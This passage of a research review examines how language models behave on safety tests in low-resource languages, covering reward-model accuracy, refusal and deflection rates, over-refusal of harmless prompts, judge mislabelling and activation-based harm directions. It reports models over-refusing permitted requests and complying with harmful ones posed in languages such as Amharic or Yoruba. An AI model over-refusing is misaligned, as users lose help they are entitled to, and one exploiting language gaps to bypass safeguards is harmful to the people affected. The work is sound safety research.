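In a stronger version of the poor-transfer view, training after pre-training can hardly work at all in low-resource languages. Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026) argue this from a review of 207 studies in *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails*. Many developers train chatbots with a reward model, a separate model that scores replies so that the chatbot can learn to produce higher-scoring ones. Lucas and colleagues report that reward models pick the better of two replies only 49% to 50% of the time in low-resource languages. A chatbot would learn nothing useful from these scores because they are no better than guesses.

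The figure comes from a single reward model, which Shen and colleagues trained in 2024 on machine-translated data. It picked the better reply 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages and 49.4% in low-resource ones. An extra training technique raised these figures to 65.9% and 49.9%. That model's failure in low-resource languages fits the result of training with its scores, which reduced the harmful share of relevant replies in those languages by only 2.4 points.

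One weak reward model is not enough to support a general claim. Its weakness could also be partly due to the translations, because a reward model can't learn which reply is better if translation has garbled both.

The other source that Lucas and colleagues cite for the figure does not contain it. *M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) tested 25 reward models in 23 languages. Average accuracy ranged from 62.8% in Arabic to 68.7% in Portuguese, and the best model, GPT-4 Turbo, scored at least 81.9% in every language. The models did worse in languages with less data, but none of the languages tested had as little as Hausa or Igbo, so the results can't show whether today's reward models still do no better than chance in such languages.

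Lucas and colleagues acknowledge that the figure comes mainly from Shen and colleagues and needs replication. But elsewhere they write that it holds regardless of model size, which a test of one model cannot establish.

Lucas and colleagues' own experiment also gives limited support to the stronger view. They tested 20 guard models on harmful content in 50 English dialects. Average accuracy was 82.8% for standard American English and 67.1% for the dialects. Fine-tuning on dialect examples raised accuracy to about 97% and nearly closed the gap, although the guards still missed about 6 percentage points more of the harmful content in six of the dialects. Lucas and colleagues emphasise this remaining gap, but the result mostly suggests that post-training can work when the examples match the language people use. English dialects are an easier case than Igbo, because models have already learned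 from a great deal of English.

### When one language is enough

Some safety training transfers well between languages. *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024) used DPO with only English data to train models not to produce toxic text. In one small multilingual model, the probability of a toxic continuation fell from 46.8% to 3.9% across 17 languages.

Avoiding toxic text may transfer between languages more easily than refusing harmful requests. A model can learn to make insults less likely whatever the prompt, and words with similar meanings in different languages often have similar internal representations. To refuse correctly, a model has to work out what the user wants, decide whether it is harmful and switch to a different kind of reply. If any of these steps failed in Hausa, refusal training in English would be less effective there.

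Judgements about quality can also transfer between languages. Small reward models trained on English data have outperformed ones trained on machine translations into Spanish, Italian, Korean or Chinese, even when scoring replies in those languages. All four languages have far more text available than Hausa, and flaws in the translations may have weakened the models trained on them.

Evidence from models' internal activity also suggests that refusal relies on some of the same mechanisms across languages. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* reports that a pattern of activity linked to refusal in English works similarly across 14 languages, a finding discussed in a later section. This is compatible with the poor-transfer view if harmful requests in some languages activate the shared mechanisms too weakly to trigger a refusal.

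For models that write out their reasoning before answering, the language of that reasoning may also affect how well safety training transfers. In the BlueDot course project *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not "Just Translate the Prompt"*, safety training with translated reasoning worked better than English-only training, often even on English tests, but the project is too small to settle the question.

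### Alarming words without their exceptions

Poor transfer explains why a model might refuse too few harmful requests in another language. It could also explain why the same model refuses too many harmless ones, if some parts of the safety training transfer better than others.

In English, a model learns that words such as "poison" often signal danger, but it also learns exceptions, such as questions about keeping poison away from children. The warning words are simple and appear in many training examples. Recognising an exception requires a better grasp of the language because it depends on how the words fit together. A model might therefore react to the Amharic word for poison almost as strongly as to the English one, but miss the context that makes a question harmless.

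A made-up example shows how this could cause both kinds of error at once. Suppose a model refuses any request with a danger score above 2. In Amharic, alarming words keep 90% of their effect on the score, reassuring context keeps 20%, and danger that is clear only from the whole request's meaning keeps 40%.

| Request | English score | Amharic score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do I keep rat poison away from children? | 3 − 3 = 0 | 2.7 − 0.6 = 2.1 | Answered in English, refused in Amharic |
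| How do I poison my neighbour? | 3 | 2.7 | Refused in both |
| How do I get my grandmother to sign over her house without noticing? | 3 | 1.2 | Refused in English, answered in Amharic |

Moving the threshold would not fix this, because the harmless question about rat poison now scores higher than the harmful one about the grandmother's house.

Lucas and colleagues come close to this explanation when they argue that a guard model can misclassify harmless text because it resembles English examples of harm, but they don't test the idea. They also cite Shen and colleagues for the claim that a GPT model refuses to discuss Indonesia's mass killings of 1965–66 in Javanese but not in English. Shen and colleagues measured refusals only on harmful prompts, so their experiments cannot support a claim about over-refusal.

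Some results from earlier sections fit the explanation poorly. The words that made GPT-5.2 refuse neutral prompts in English did not do so in Swahili, and GPT-4o-mini gave fewer false refusals in Chinese than in English, so the warning signs do not always carry over. The models that Garg and colleagues tested also over-refused more in Indian languages, although most of the prompts contained nothing alarming.

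None of these experiments tests the explanation directly. To do so, researchers could train two copies of a model on English refusals and train only one of them to answer harmless look-alikes in English. They would then compare how often each copy refuses harmless requests, with and without alarming words, in English and in a low-resource language. If the explanation is right, the look-alikes should reduce over-refusal much more in English than in the other language, and adding look-alikes in that language should close much of the gap.

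The training experiments in this section can't replace such a test, because RefusEU and the datasets for targeted training pair harmful requests with refusals and contain no exceptions that could transfer. Miao and colleagues did check their trained models for over-refusal on *XSTest*. Refusals of its safe prompts fell slightly in Gemma-2-9B and Llama 3.1 8B but rose from 1.6% to 5.6% in Qwen3-8B. They did not break these results down by language, so it is unclear whether the extra refusals would be more common in Swahili or Bengali than in English.

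## The view that apparent caution is a failure to understand

A model may appear cautious in a low-resource language because it did not understand the request. For example, a model that cannot follow a Yoruba request for forged exam results cannot help with the forgery, so its failure to help is not evidence of caution. The threshold and transfer explanations both assume instead that the model understood the request and then made the wrong decision about it.

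Shen and colleagues reported in 2024 that GPT-4 gave relevant replies to almost all malicious prompts in high-resource languages but to only about 80% in low-resource ones. Confusion was only part of the problem, because 35% of GPT-4's replies in the low-resource languages were harmful, compared with 1% in the high-resource ones.

Some confused replies are easy to recognise. The examples in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) include endless repetition, copies of the user's prompt, invented content and, in Amharic, corrupted script. A test with only two labels, safe and harmful, would count them all as safe. *RedVox* (2026), a test of speech models, therefore has a separate label, "Safe by Accident", for harmless replies to a misunderstood request.

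### Harmful prompts in African languages

The most detailed evidence comes from *TukaBench*, for which Akinode and colleagues prepared 543 harmful prompts in each of seven languages: Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Chichewa, Swahili, Yoruba and isiXhosa. They took 100 prompts from an existing English test, adapted the same 100 to African settings, and had people in Nigeria write another 343 about local harms such as exam fraud. Native speakers corrected machine translations of all 543 prompts. GPT-4.1 then labelled each model reply as a refusal, a deflection or harmful compliance.

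The table shows the results for harmful prompts, averaged over all 16 models and for five of them. The African figures leave out isiXhosa, which some models did not complete.

| Model | Refusal, English (%) | Refusal, African (%) | Deflection, English (%) | Deflection, African (%) | Compliance, English (%) | Compliance, African (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 | 78.1 | 62.7 | 6.1 | 20.1 | 15.8 | 17.2 |
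| GPT-3.5 | 56.3 | 17.8 | 3.8 | 44.1 | 39.9 | 38.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 90.7 | 83.1 | 3.5 | 7.6 | 5.8 | 9.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.0 | 43.4 | 5.0 | 24.0 | 13.9 | 32.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.7 | 79.9 | 8.4 | 12.6 | 10.9 | 7.5 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 64.8 | 75.5 | 9.1 | 8.9 | 26.1 | 15.6 |

On average, refusal was 15.4 points lower in African languages than in English, deflection was 14.0 points higher, and harmful compliance barely changed. Deflection rose for every model except Gemma-3-27B, while harmful compliance rose for ten models and fell for six. Judged only by harmful compliance, the models would have seemed about as safe in African languages as in English, although they refused far less often.

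The averages do not show what happened to each prompt. A model could give a confused reply to one prompt it answered in English and a harmful answer to another it refused in English. Misunderstanding also explains much less of the behaviour of some models than of others. Claude Haiku 4.5's refusal rate was 37.6 percentage points lower in the African languages, and harmful compliance accounted for about half of that drop. The model must have understood those requests well enough to help. Gemma-3-27B refused more often in both the African and Indic languages, so its behaviour looks more like a lower threshold for refusal than like confusion.

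Local detail made prompts harder for GPT-4o to follow in the six African languages. It deflected an average of 8% of the directly translated prompts and 18% of the versions with African names and institutions. In English, the figures were 2% and 3%, so the difficulty came from combining local references with a language that GPT-4o handles less well.

Amharic prompts drew more deflections than expected for a language with its level of resources. GPT-4o deflected 44% of the locally written prompts in Amharic and 15% in Hausa, which Akinode and colleagues place in a similar resource tier. They suspect the Ge'ez script causes the difference, because models break it into many more tokens than Latin text. This is plausible, but Amharic is the only tested language with a non-Latin script, so the results cannot separate the effect of the script from that of the language's other features.

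### Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones

If models became more cautious in African languages, they should also have refused more harmless prompts. Akinode and colleagues tested this with 100 harmless prompts per language, and refusal did not rise. GPT-5.2 refused 72% of them in English and between 45% (Amharic) and 68% (Swahili) in the African languages. For the eight models with published results, the averages over six African languages were:

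- refusal fell from 48% in English to 40%;
- deflection rose from 13% to 28%;
- compliance fell from 40% to 33%.

Refusal was higher than in English in only 9 of the 48 combinations of model and African language.

The English refusal rates are very high because these prompts, such as the one about getting an edge in online exams, closely resemble harmful ones. The labelling may also have raised them. The published instructions for GPT-4.1 describe the user's prompt as a harmful request and include no label for ordinary help, which could bias the labels if the same instructions were used for harmless prompts.

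These results therefore provide little evidence about the kind of everyday requests that Garg and colleagues mostly used. GPT-5.2 complied with 16% of the harmless prompts in English and 24% in the African languages. It may have complied more often in those languages partly because it detected fewer apparent risks.

### Adding English to the request

Many bilingual speakers mix English with another language within a sentence. Mixed prompts are a useful test because the English words should make a request easier for a model to understand without changing what the user wants. Akinode and colleagues produced mixed versions of the 343 locally written harmful prompts in six languages and had native speakers correct them.

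Ten of the 12 models with complete results deflected less often when the prompt contained some English. GPT-4o's deflection rate fell from about 22% to 13%, and its harmful compliance fell slightly, so its refusals rose by about 10 points. GPT-5.2's refusals rose by 7 to 8 points. Both models had apparently failed to refuse some harmful requests because they did not understand them.

The rise in refusals alone also fits the poor-transfer view, since English words may activate safety training the model learned in English. The fall in deflections is better evidence of a comprehension problem, because a model that understood a request but had not learned to refuse it would be more likely to answer it than to reply off-target.

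By contrast, two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen-3.5-27B, deflected over 20 points more often on the mixed prompts. Adding English is unlikely to have made the requests that much harder to understand, so at least some deflections must have another cause.

A model that understands more may comply with more harmful requests as well as refuse more. On the locally written Amharic prompts, deflection fell from 50% for Grok-3 to 27% for its successor, Grok-4.3, while refusals rose from 37% to 54% and harmful compliance from 13% to 18%. From GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, by contrast, deflection and harmful compliance both fell. If developers improve a model's Amharic without improving its safety training in Amharic, some confused replies could become harmful answers.

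### Low harm without refusal

The same problem occurs in languages with much more data. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested ten leading models and 27 local ones built mainly for a national language. The benchmark covers ten country-language pairs, including France with French, India with Hindi and Türkiye with Turkish, and none involves a low-resource language. For each country, the models received 450 harmful requests disguised as legitimate ones.

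GPT-5.2 judged each reply on whether it gave harmful information, gave partial or indirect help, and recognised the harmful intent. Any help, full or partial, counts towards the attack success rate. A reply that gives no help and recognises the intent is "ideal safe", meaning a proper refusal. A reply that gives no help but is irrelevant or incoherent is "neutral safe". The Neutral-Safe Rate is the share of neutral-safe replies among all valid ones, so

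attack success rate + Neutral-Safe Rate + ideal-safe rate = 100%.

Among the 27 local models, attack success and the Neutral-Safe Rate were correlated at −0.81. Models that helped with harmful requests less often tended to give more irrelevant or incoherent replies, which Choi and colleagues call "comprehension-masked safety". The leading models had Neutral-Safe Rates close to 0%.

The correlation is less decisive than it sounds. The three rates must add up to 100%, so a model with a higher Neutral-Safe Rate has less room for successful attacks. If every model had properly refused 20% of requests, the correlation would be −1 regardless of what the models understood. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation is partly structural.

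Results for individual models are more informative. Seven local models had attack success rates below 35%, and four of those gave more neutral-safe replies than proper refusals. The table shows these four and two of the others. The last column shows how often each model's replies engaged with the user's situation in a separate set of harmless everyday requests.

| Model | Country | Attack success (%) | Neutral safe (%) | Ideal safe (%) | Engaged with harmless requests (%) |
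|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CroissantLLM | France | 8.0 | 62.9 | 29.1 | 25 |
| Kumru-2B | Türkiye | 17.6 | 44.7 | 37.7 | 57 |
| Teuken-7B | Germany | 17.6 | 54.4 | 28.0 | 78 |
| Param2-17B | India | 24.2 | 72.7 | 3.1 | 92 |
| SOLAR-100B | South Korea | 32.0 | 33.1 | 34.9 | 99 |
| Sarvam-105B | India | 34.7 | 1.6 | 63.7 | 100 |

CroissantLLM is the clearest case of accidental safety. Its attack success rate of 8% is close to that of Claude Opus 4.6 (5.9%), but it usually failed to engage even with harmless requests. It also scored 21.6% on a four-option exam in French, where guessing would score 25%. Kumru-2B did about as badly in Turkish. By contrast, Sarvam-105B had a low attack success rate because it properly refused nearly two-thirds of the harmful requests.

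Misunderstanding is a weaker explanation for SOLAR-100B. It scored 82% on the exam in Korean and engaged with nearly every harmless request, but a third of its replies to harmful requests were classed as neutral safe. These disguised requests may have been harder to follow than everyday ones, or the model may have been avoiding the subject.

### Testing comprehension separately

Asking a model to summarise a request tests its understanding more directly. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) asked ten models to summarise, in English, the goals of harmful requests. Four small models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, identified 99.2% of the goals when the requests were in English, but between 10.0% and 48.4% when they were in Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole. The larger open models and the commercial ones identified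 60.1% to 94.7% in these four languages.

In the main experiment, the models could fetch a web page that helped with the harmful task. The small models' unusable answers rose from 8.2% of replies in English to 22.0% in the four lower-resource languages, while refusals stayed near 25%. Harmful answers fell from 64.3% to 52.7%, which could be mistaken for extra caution.

Nawal and colleagues then divided the requests, excluding those about copyrighted text, by whether the model had summarised them correctly. When the small models understood a request, they gave harmful answers about as often in the lower-resource languages (71.0%) as for the same tasks in English (67.9%). When they did not understand it, the rate fell from 63.8% in English to 53.7% in the lower-resource languages. So the models became less harmful mainly where they failed to understand. They still often gave harmful answers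 to requests they did not understand, probably because the web page was in English and contained most of what the task needed.

Refusal was more often genuine in the stronger models. Nawal and colleagues also sent requests in English but required answers in the language of a translated page. When that language was Igbo or Swahili, only 17.9% of the small models' harmless answers were refusals, and 79.2% were unusable or declined because of language difficulties. For the larger open models and the commercial ones, refusals made up 70.4% to 90.9% of harmless answers in every language tested. The exact shares are uncertain because a language model sorted these answers and no human checked its labels, but the contrast is large.

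Some small models named language as their reason for declining, as the justified-caution view would predict. They did so for 25.7% of harmless requests that required an answer in Hindi, 16.9% in Swahili and 19.3% in Igbo. If this were careful abstention, it should have been more common in Igbo than in Hindi, because the models were far less able to produce a usable answer in Igbo.

*AfriGuard*'s results also suggest that the problem shrinks as models improve. GPT-5.6 Luna, a recent OpenAI model, scored 86.2 out of 100 for the linguistic quality of its replies in ten African languages and 96.7 for safety, close to its English safety score of 98.8. The high quality score makes it unlikely that its replies in these languages were safe only because they were poorly written.

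### How deflections become refusals in the data

A confused reply can raise a measured refusal rate if the judge mislabels it. Let r be the true share of refusals, d the share of deflections, and f the fraction of deflections that the judge calls refusals. If the judge makes no other errors,

measured refusal = r + f × d.

Suppose a model refuses 5% of harmless requests in both English and Amharic. It never deflects in English but deflects 20% of requests in Amharic, and the judge labels 30% of those deflections as refusals. Measured refusal is 5% in English and 5% + 0.3 × 20% = 11% in Amharic. The 6-point rise comes entirely from labelling, with no change in caution.

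An error of this size could account for the entire gap of roughly 5 points between English and the Indic languages on harmless prompts in Garg and colleagues' results. Their judge counted any reply without substantive help as a refusal, so f could have been close to 1, and a deflection rate of about 5% would then have been enough to produce the gap. They did not count deflections separately, so their results do not show how much of the gap is real. Confused replies were common in some Indic languages, judging by the many ambiguous Odia replies in *IndicSafe*.

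On harmful requests, the same error understates the loss of safety. If true refusal falls from 80% to 60% and deflection rises from 5% to 25%, the judge will record a fall in refusal from 81.5% to 67.5%, which is 14 points instead of the true 20.

Native speakers' labels suggest that errors like these are common. Akinode and colleagues asked three native speakers of each of six languages to label five models' replies to the same 50 harmful prompts. GPT-4.1 matched the speakers' majority view most often in Swahili.

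They did not publish a breakdown of the disagreements, but their other results suggest the direction of those disagreements. The refusal and deflection rates in the table are averages calculated from their figures for GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Grok-3 and DeepSeek-3.2, while the agreement rates also include Grok-4. GPT-4.1's labels cover all 343 locally written prompts, while the speakers' labels cover only the 50.

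| Language | Agreement (%) | Refusals, GPT-4.1 (%) | Refusals, speakers (%) | Deflections, GPT-4.1 (%) | Deflections, speakers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 80 | 66 | 58 | 11 | 11 |
| Hausa | 70 | 62 | 40 | 16 | 11 |
| Chichewa | 66 | 56 | 29 | 22 | 23 |
| Yoruba | 61 | 53 | 22 | 25 | 43 |
| Igbo | 58 | 57 | 20 | 18 | 54 |
| Amharic | 57 | 43 | 15 | 41 | 61 |

In Swahili, GPT-4.1's labels and the speakers' labels give similar refusal rates. In the other five languages, the rate from GPT-4.1's labels is 22 to 37 percentage points higher. The 50 prompts were the same in every language, so even if they were harder to refuse than the rest, that would not explain why the gap is so much smaller in Swahili. GPT-4.1 probably labelled many replies as refusals that speakers would not have.

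In Igbo, Yoruba and Amharic, many of these apparent refusals were probably deflections. In Hausa and Chichewa, they were more likely harmful answers, because the speakers labelled about half of the replies as harmful compliance, while GPT-4.1 labelled about 22% of its larger set that way. This weakens the main result, that harmful compliance barely differed between English and the African languages. The speakers did not label any English replies, so their labels cannot be used to make the same comparison.

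Native speakers' labels are also an imperfect standard. The three speakers chose three different labels for 36 of the 250 Amharic replies, compared with 4 of 250 in Igbo. Some replies may be too garbled for anyone to classify reliably.

Newer judges help only a little. Akinode and colleagues found that average agreement with the speakers was 65% for GPT-4.1, 68% for Claude Opus 5 and 70% for Gemini 3.5. Training a classifier on the languages concerned may work better. In *AfriGuard*, an existing multilingual refusal detector scored below 70 on F1 on replies in African languages, while one trained on such replies scored above 90.

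### Could some deflections be deliberate?

The main objection to this view is that a deflection can be a soft refusal. A model may understand a request, recognise the danger and change the subject. In the Farsi example that Vij and colleagues recorded, the model answered a question about malware with general information about software development, which could have been either a mistake or an evasion.

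*TukaBench* defines deflection broadly enough to include both misunderstanding and deliberate caution. Akinode and colleagues interpret deflections mainly as failures of comprehension, but their instructions to GPT-4.1 also cover "incomplete, or evasive" replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro deflected 21.9% of harmful prompts in English, which it surely understood. Nawal and colleagues also allow that models may withhold help deliberately. When they excluded generic answers from the failures for this reason, the share of unusable or language-related answers in Igbo and Swahili fell from 79.2% to 62.5%.

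A model that deflects out of caution should do so mostly on harmful requests, while a model that fails to understand should also deflect on harmless ones. In *TukaBench*, the eight models with published results deflected on an average of 9% of the directly translated harmful prompts in six African languages, but 28% of the harmless ones. All eight deflected more often on the harmless prompts, so caution is unlikely to explain most of these deflections.

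The comparison also suggests that models may refuse some requests without understanding them. A model can refuse a harmful request after recognising one alarming word, but it has to understand all of a harmless request to answer it well. If models do refuse in this way, deflection rates on harmful prompts understate how often models misunderstand those prompts, because some refusals also follow from misunderstanding.

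Some models in *XL-SafetyBench* had the opposite pattern. Param2-17B engaged with 92% of harmless requests, but 72.7% of its replies to harmful ones were "neutral safe". This selective failure could be deliberate, but the harmful requests were also disguised, which made them harder to interpret. A fair comparison would use harmless requests of similar length and complexity.

Another test is to add an English translation to the request, which should make confused deflections less common but leave deliberate ones in place. Deflections fell on mixed-language prompts, which suggests that many were due to confusion, at least in 10 of the 12 models. Better comprehension alone cannot explain the result for Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose deflection rate fell from about 60% to 9%, well below its rate on harmful prompts in plain English.

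Researchers could also examine a model's internal activations to check whether it recognised the harm. Aziz and colleagues found that activations still distinguish harmful from harmless requests in low-resource languages. But a model could recognise that a request is harmful and still produce a confused reply because it writes the language badly.

A stronger test would combine these methods on the same prompts. Researchers would collect the deflections, ask the model in a new conversation to explain each request in English, and repeat the request with a translation attached. If the model explained the request correctly and still deflected with the translation, the deflection was probably deliberate. If it explained the request wrongly but refused or answered once it had the translation, it had probably misunderstood the original. Nawal and colleagues came closest, but they compared comprehension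 only with whether an answer was harmful, and did not check whether the model had understood the requests it deflected.

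## Whether models recognise harm in the languages where they fail to refuse

The threshold view predicts that a model which answers harmful requests in Khmer still scores them as more harmful than harmless ones. On the transfer view, the model may barely recognise the requests as harmful, or it may recognise the harm but not have learned to refuse. Researchers test these possibilities by examining the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a request.

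Studies of these activations seem to contradict each other. Aziz and colleagues concluded that models usually detect the harm in low-resource languages but fail to refuse. Two months later, *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* reported that almost none of the English safety signal remains in four African languages. Much of the conflict probably comes from differences in the requests the studies used.

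### A direction and a score for harm

A language model processes text in a series of layers. After each layer it has a list of numbers for every token, and in Qwen2.5-7B each list has 3,584 numbers. Let h(x) be the list for the last token of request x at some chosen layer. Researchers average h(x) over many harmful requests to get μ_H, and over many harmless ones to get μ_N. The harmfulness direction is the difference between these averages, scaled to a length of 1:

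v = (μ_H − μ_N) / ‖μ_H − μ_N‖.

The harmfulness score of a request is then

s(x) = h(x) · v.

Suppose each list had only two numbers, with averages of (4, 1) for harmful requests and (1, −3) for harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has a length of 5, so v is (0.6, 0.8). Harmful requests score 3.2 on average and harmless ones −1.8. A new request with activations of (2, 1) scores 2.0, much closer to the harmful average.

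Researchers can calculate v from English requests and use it to score requests in Khmer. The AUC then measures how often a harmful Khmer request scores above a harmless one.

### Scores in 23 languages

Aziz and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B on 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests in each of 23 languages. The requests came from English collections and were translated with Google Translate. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in the ten high-resource languages, 78.9% in the seven medium-resource languages and 43.9% in the six low-resource languages. They refused 9.8% of harmless requests in the low-resource group, compared with about 1% in the high-resource group.

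The researchers calculated one direction per model from all ten high-resource languages together, at a middle layer (15 in Qwen, 20 in Gemma and 10 in Llama). The scores had an AUC above 0.85 in most languages. Even the weakest results were far above chance, although Qwen refused only 4.4% of harmful requests in Amharic. In all three models, harmful requests scored lower on average in the low-resource languages than in the high-resource ones. A threshold that suits English would therefore miss more harmful requests in the low-resource languages.

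This fits the threshold view well, but the refusal rates do not fit it as neatly. If refusal scores follow the bell curves used earlier for guard models, a pair of refusal rates implies a distance between harmful and harmless requests:

distance = Φ⁻¹(harmful refusal rate) − Φ⁻¹(harmless refusal rate),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations. Moving the threshold changes both rates but leaves this distance the same. The table applies the formula to Aziz and colleagues' results for English, Swahili and Amharic.

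| Model | Language | Harmful refused (%) | Harmless refused (%) | Implied distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | English | 97.9 | 2.0 | 4.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Swahili | 86.2 | 1.0 | 3.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Amharic | 72.7 | 14.4 | 1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | English | 92.7 | 0.4 | 4.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Swahili | 38.6 | 0.8 | 2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Amharic | 9.8 | 7.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | English | 89.5 | 0.4 | 3.9 |
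| Qwen2.5-7B | Swahili | 22.9 | 9.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Amharic | 4.4 | 5.4 | −0.1 |

Gemma's behaviour in Swahili is close to a pure change of threshold, since most of the distance between harmful and harmless requests remains. Qwen's is not, because it refuses harmful requests in Swahili at nearly the same rate as harmless ones. If Qwen's Swahili scores reach an AUC of 0.85, which implies a distance of about 1.5, they contain information about harm that its refusals do not reflect.

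The distances are approximate. GPT-4o-mini judged the replies, and it agreed with human annotators on 92.5% of a sample of 600. In most of the disagreements, it had labelled an answer as a refusal. It was also instructed not to count garbled or irrelevant replies as refusals, so some of the apparent failures to refuse must be deflections.

A high AUC does not show that safety training carried over, either. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) measured harmfulness directions in English in four families of small models, each with a version from before post-training, an ordinary chat version and a version with its refusals removed. Within each family, the AUC differed by at most 0.03 between versions. Models therefore seem to learn to distinguish harmful requests mainly in pre-training, before they learn to refuse. A model could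 have learned to recognise harm in Khmer during pre-training without ever learning to refuse in that language, as the transfer view suggests.

### What recalibration recovers

To see whether the models could make better use of the signal, Aziz and colleagues trained a small classifier on activations from the high-resource languages, then adjusted it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each low-resource language. Their method pushed the model towards refusing when the classifier flagged a request, and towards answering otherwise.

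With this method, selectivity (the difference between the two refusal rates) averaged 54.5 points across the six low-resource languages, compared with about 34 for the unmodified models. This closed about two-fifths of the gap to the high-resource languages, where selectivity averaged nearly 87. Two earlier methods, CAST and AdaSteer, averaged 33.6 and 6.8 with the same data. CAST therefore gave no overall improvement, and AdaSteer lowered selectivity by making the models refuse more than half of all harmless requests.

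The improvement did not always depend on examples in the language concerned:

| Model | Unmodified | High-resource data only | With 32 local examples per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |

Llama behaved as the threshold view predicts. A threshold from high-resource languages reduced its selectivity, while using a few local examples more than doubled it. Qwen and Gemma got most of their improvement without local examples. The threshold from high-resource languages already worked fairly well on the classifier's scores for these two models, and much of the benefit came from making them act on those scores.

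The method barely changed scores on a multiple-choice exam, which Aziz and colleagues take as evidence that it does not damage the models' general ability. But in the four low-resource languages the exam covers, the models started at only 23% to 35%, and guessing would give 25%, so they had little ability on this exam to lose.

### A weak signal in four African languages

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* introduced LoDNA, a set of prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili translated from an existing English set of questions that models should not answer. Native speakers corrected the translations and wrote a second version of each prompt with more natural local wording. The main measurements come from layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model.

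The researchers first calculated the difference between the average activations for unsafe and safe English prompts. Call this r_en, without scaling it to a length of 1. They calculated the same difference, r_L, for each African language L. The retained component is the share of the English difference that reappears in the other language:

retained component = (r_en · r_L) / (r_en · r_en) × 100%.

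If r_en were (3, 4) and r_L were (1, 0), the retained component would be 3/25, or 12%. If the two differences were identical, it would be 100%. A negative value means that, on average, harmful prompts in that language score lower than safe ones on the English direction.

The table shows the results for the literal translations.

| Language | Llama-3.1-8B (%) | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Mistral-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
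| Swahili | 27.3 | −1.1 | −7.4 |
| Twi | 5.8 | 8.6 | 3.7 |
| Hausa | −1.6 | 1.0 | −0.6 |
| Amharic | −7.4 | −1.2 | 2.1 |

Only Swahili in Llama passed 10%. There, the Swahili difference pointed partly in the same direction as the English one (cosine similarity 0.46, where 1 is the same direction and 0 is a right angle) and was about 59% as long. The locally worded prompts gave similar results, including 27.7% for Swahili in Llama, so cultural wording does not seem to be the main cause of the low values.

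The researchers conclude that models lack a universal representation of harm in these languages, but another of their results fits this conclusion less well. In Mistral, a classifier trained on English activations gave harmful Swahili prompts fairly high probabilities of being unsafe, even though the retained component there was negative. The classifier may have detected harm through other features, or it may have rated Swahili text in general as likely unsafe. These explanations can't be distinguished without the classifier's results on safe Swahili prompts.

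### Belarusian, Tajik and Bashkir

The idea of a universal representation comes largely from *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*. It reports that refusal directions calculated in different languages are roughly parallel, and attributes the failures outside English to poorer separation between harmful and harmless requests. But only one of its 14 languages, Yoruba, is low-resource by the usual Common Crawl cutoff. Yoruba was also the clear exception on safety, with the three main models failing to refuse 57% to 83% of harmful requests.

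Ivanova repeated the study with Belarusian, Tajik and Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia, using Qwen2.5-14B. The table shows how often the model complied with harmful requests, counting every reply that was not a refusal, even a confused one, as compliance. It also gives silhouette scores, which compare how close each request's activations are to those of its own group, harmful or harmless, and to those of the other group. A score of 1 means the two groups are tight and far apart, and 0 means they overlap.

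| Language | Compliance (%) | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9 | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7 | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 61.5 | 0.085 |
| Bashkir | 87.9 | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 92.0 | 0.065 |

Ivanova concludes that universality is a matter of degree. Altering the English and Belarusian directions inside the model affected refusal in other languages, while altering the Bashkir and Tajik ones had little reliable effect. The Belarusian direction was also close to the English one, and the Bashkir direction was almost at a right angle to it.

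Belarusian may benefit from its similarity to Russian, which has far more training text. Tajik gets no obvious benefit from its similarity to Persian, perhaps because Tajik is written in Cyrillic and Persian in Arabic script. Translation errors could also contribute, since Ivanova checked the translations using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi rather than consulting native speakers.

The low silhouette scores do not necessarily conflict with the high AUCs that Aziz and colleagues found. A silhouette score uses distances over many numbers at once, most of which may have nothing to do with harm, so it can be low even when the two groups are easy to tell apart along one direction. Suppose each activation has 100 numbers, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the groups differ by 4 on just one of them. That number alone gives an AUC of 0.998, but the silhouette score is only about 0.04.

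That direction may also look weaker than it is when measured at only one layer. Ivanova compared the languages at layer 30, but the Bashkir direction was closest to the English one at around layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik direction at around layers 20 to 25.

### Why the measurements disagree

The LoDNA results are harder to reconcile with those of Aziz and colleagues. The retained component depends only on the difference between two averages, so, like AUC, it stays the same if every request in a language scores lower by the same amount.

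The retained component depends on the scale of the scores, while AUC does not. If the gap between harmful and harmless scores and the spread within each group both shrink to a tenth of their English size, the retained component falls to 10% but AUC stays the same. AUC can therefore be high even when the retained component is small but positive.

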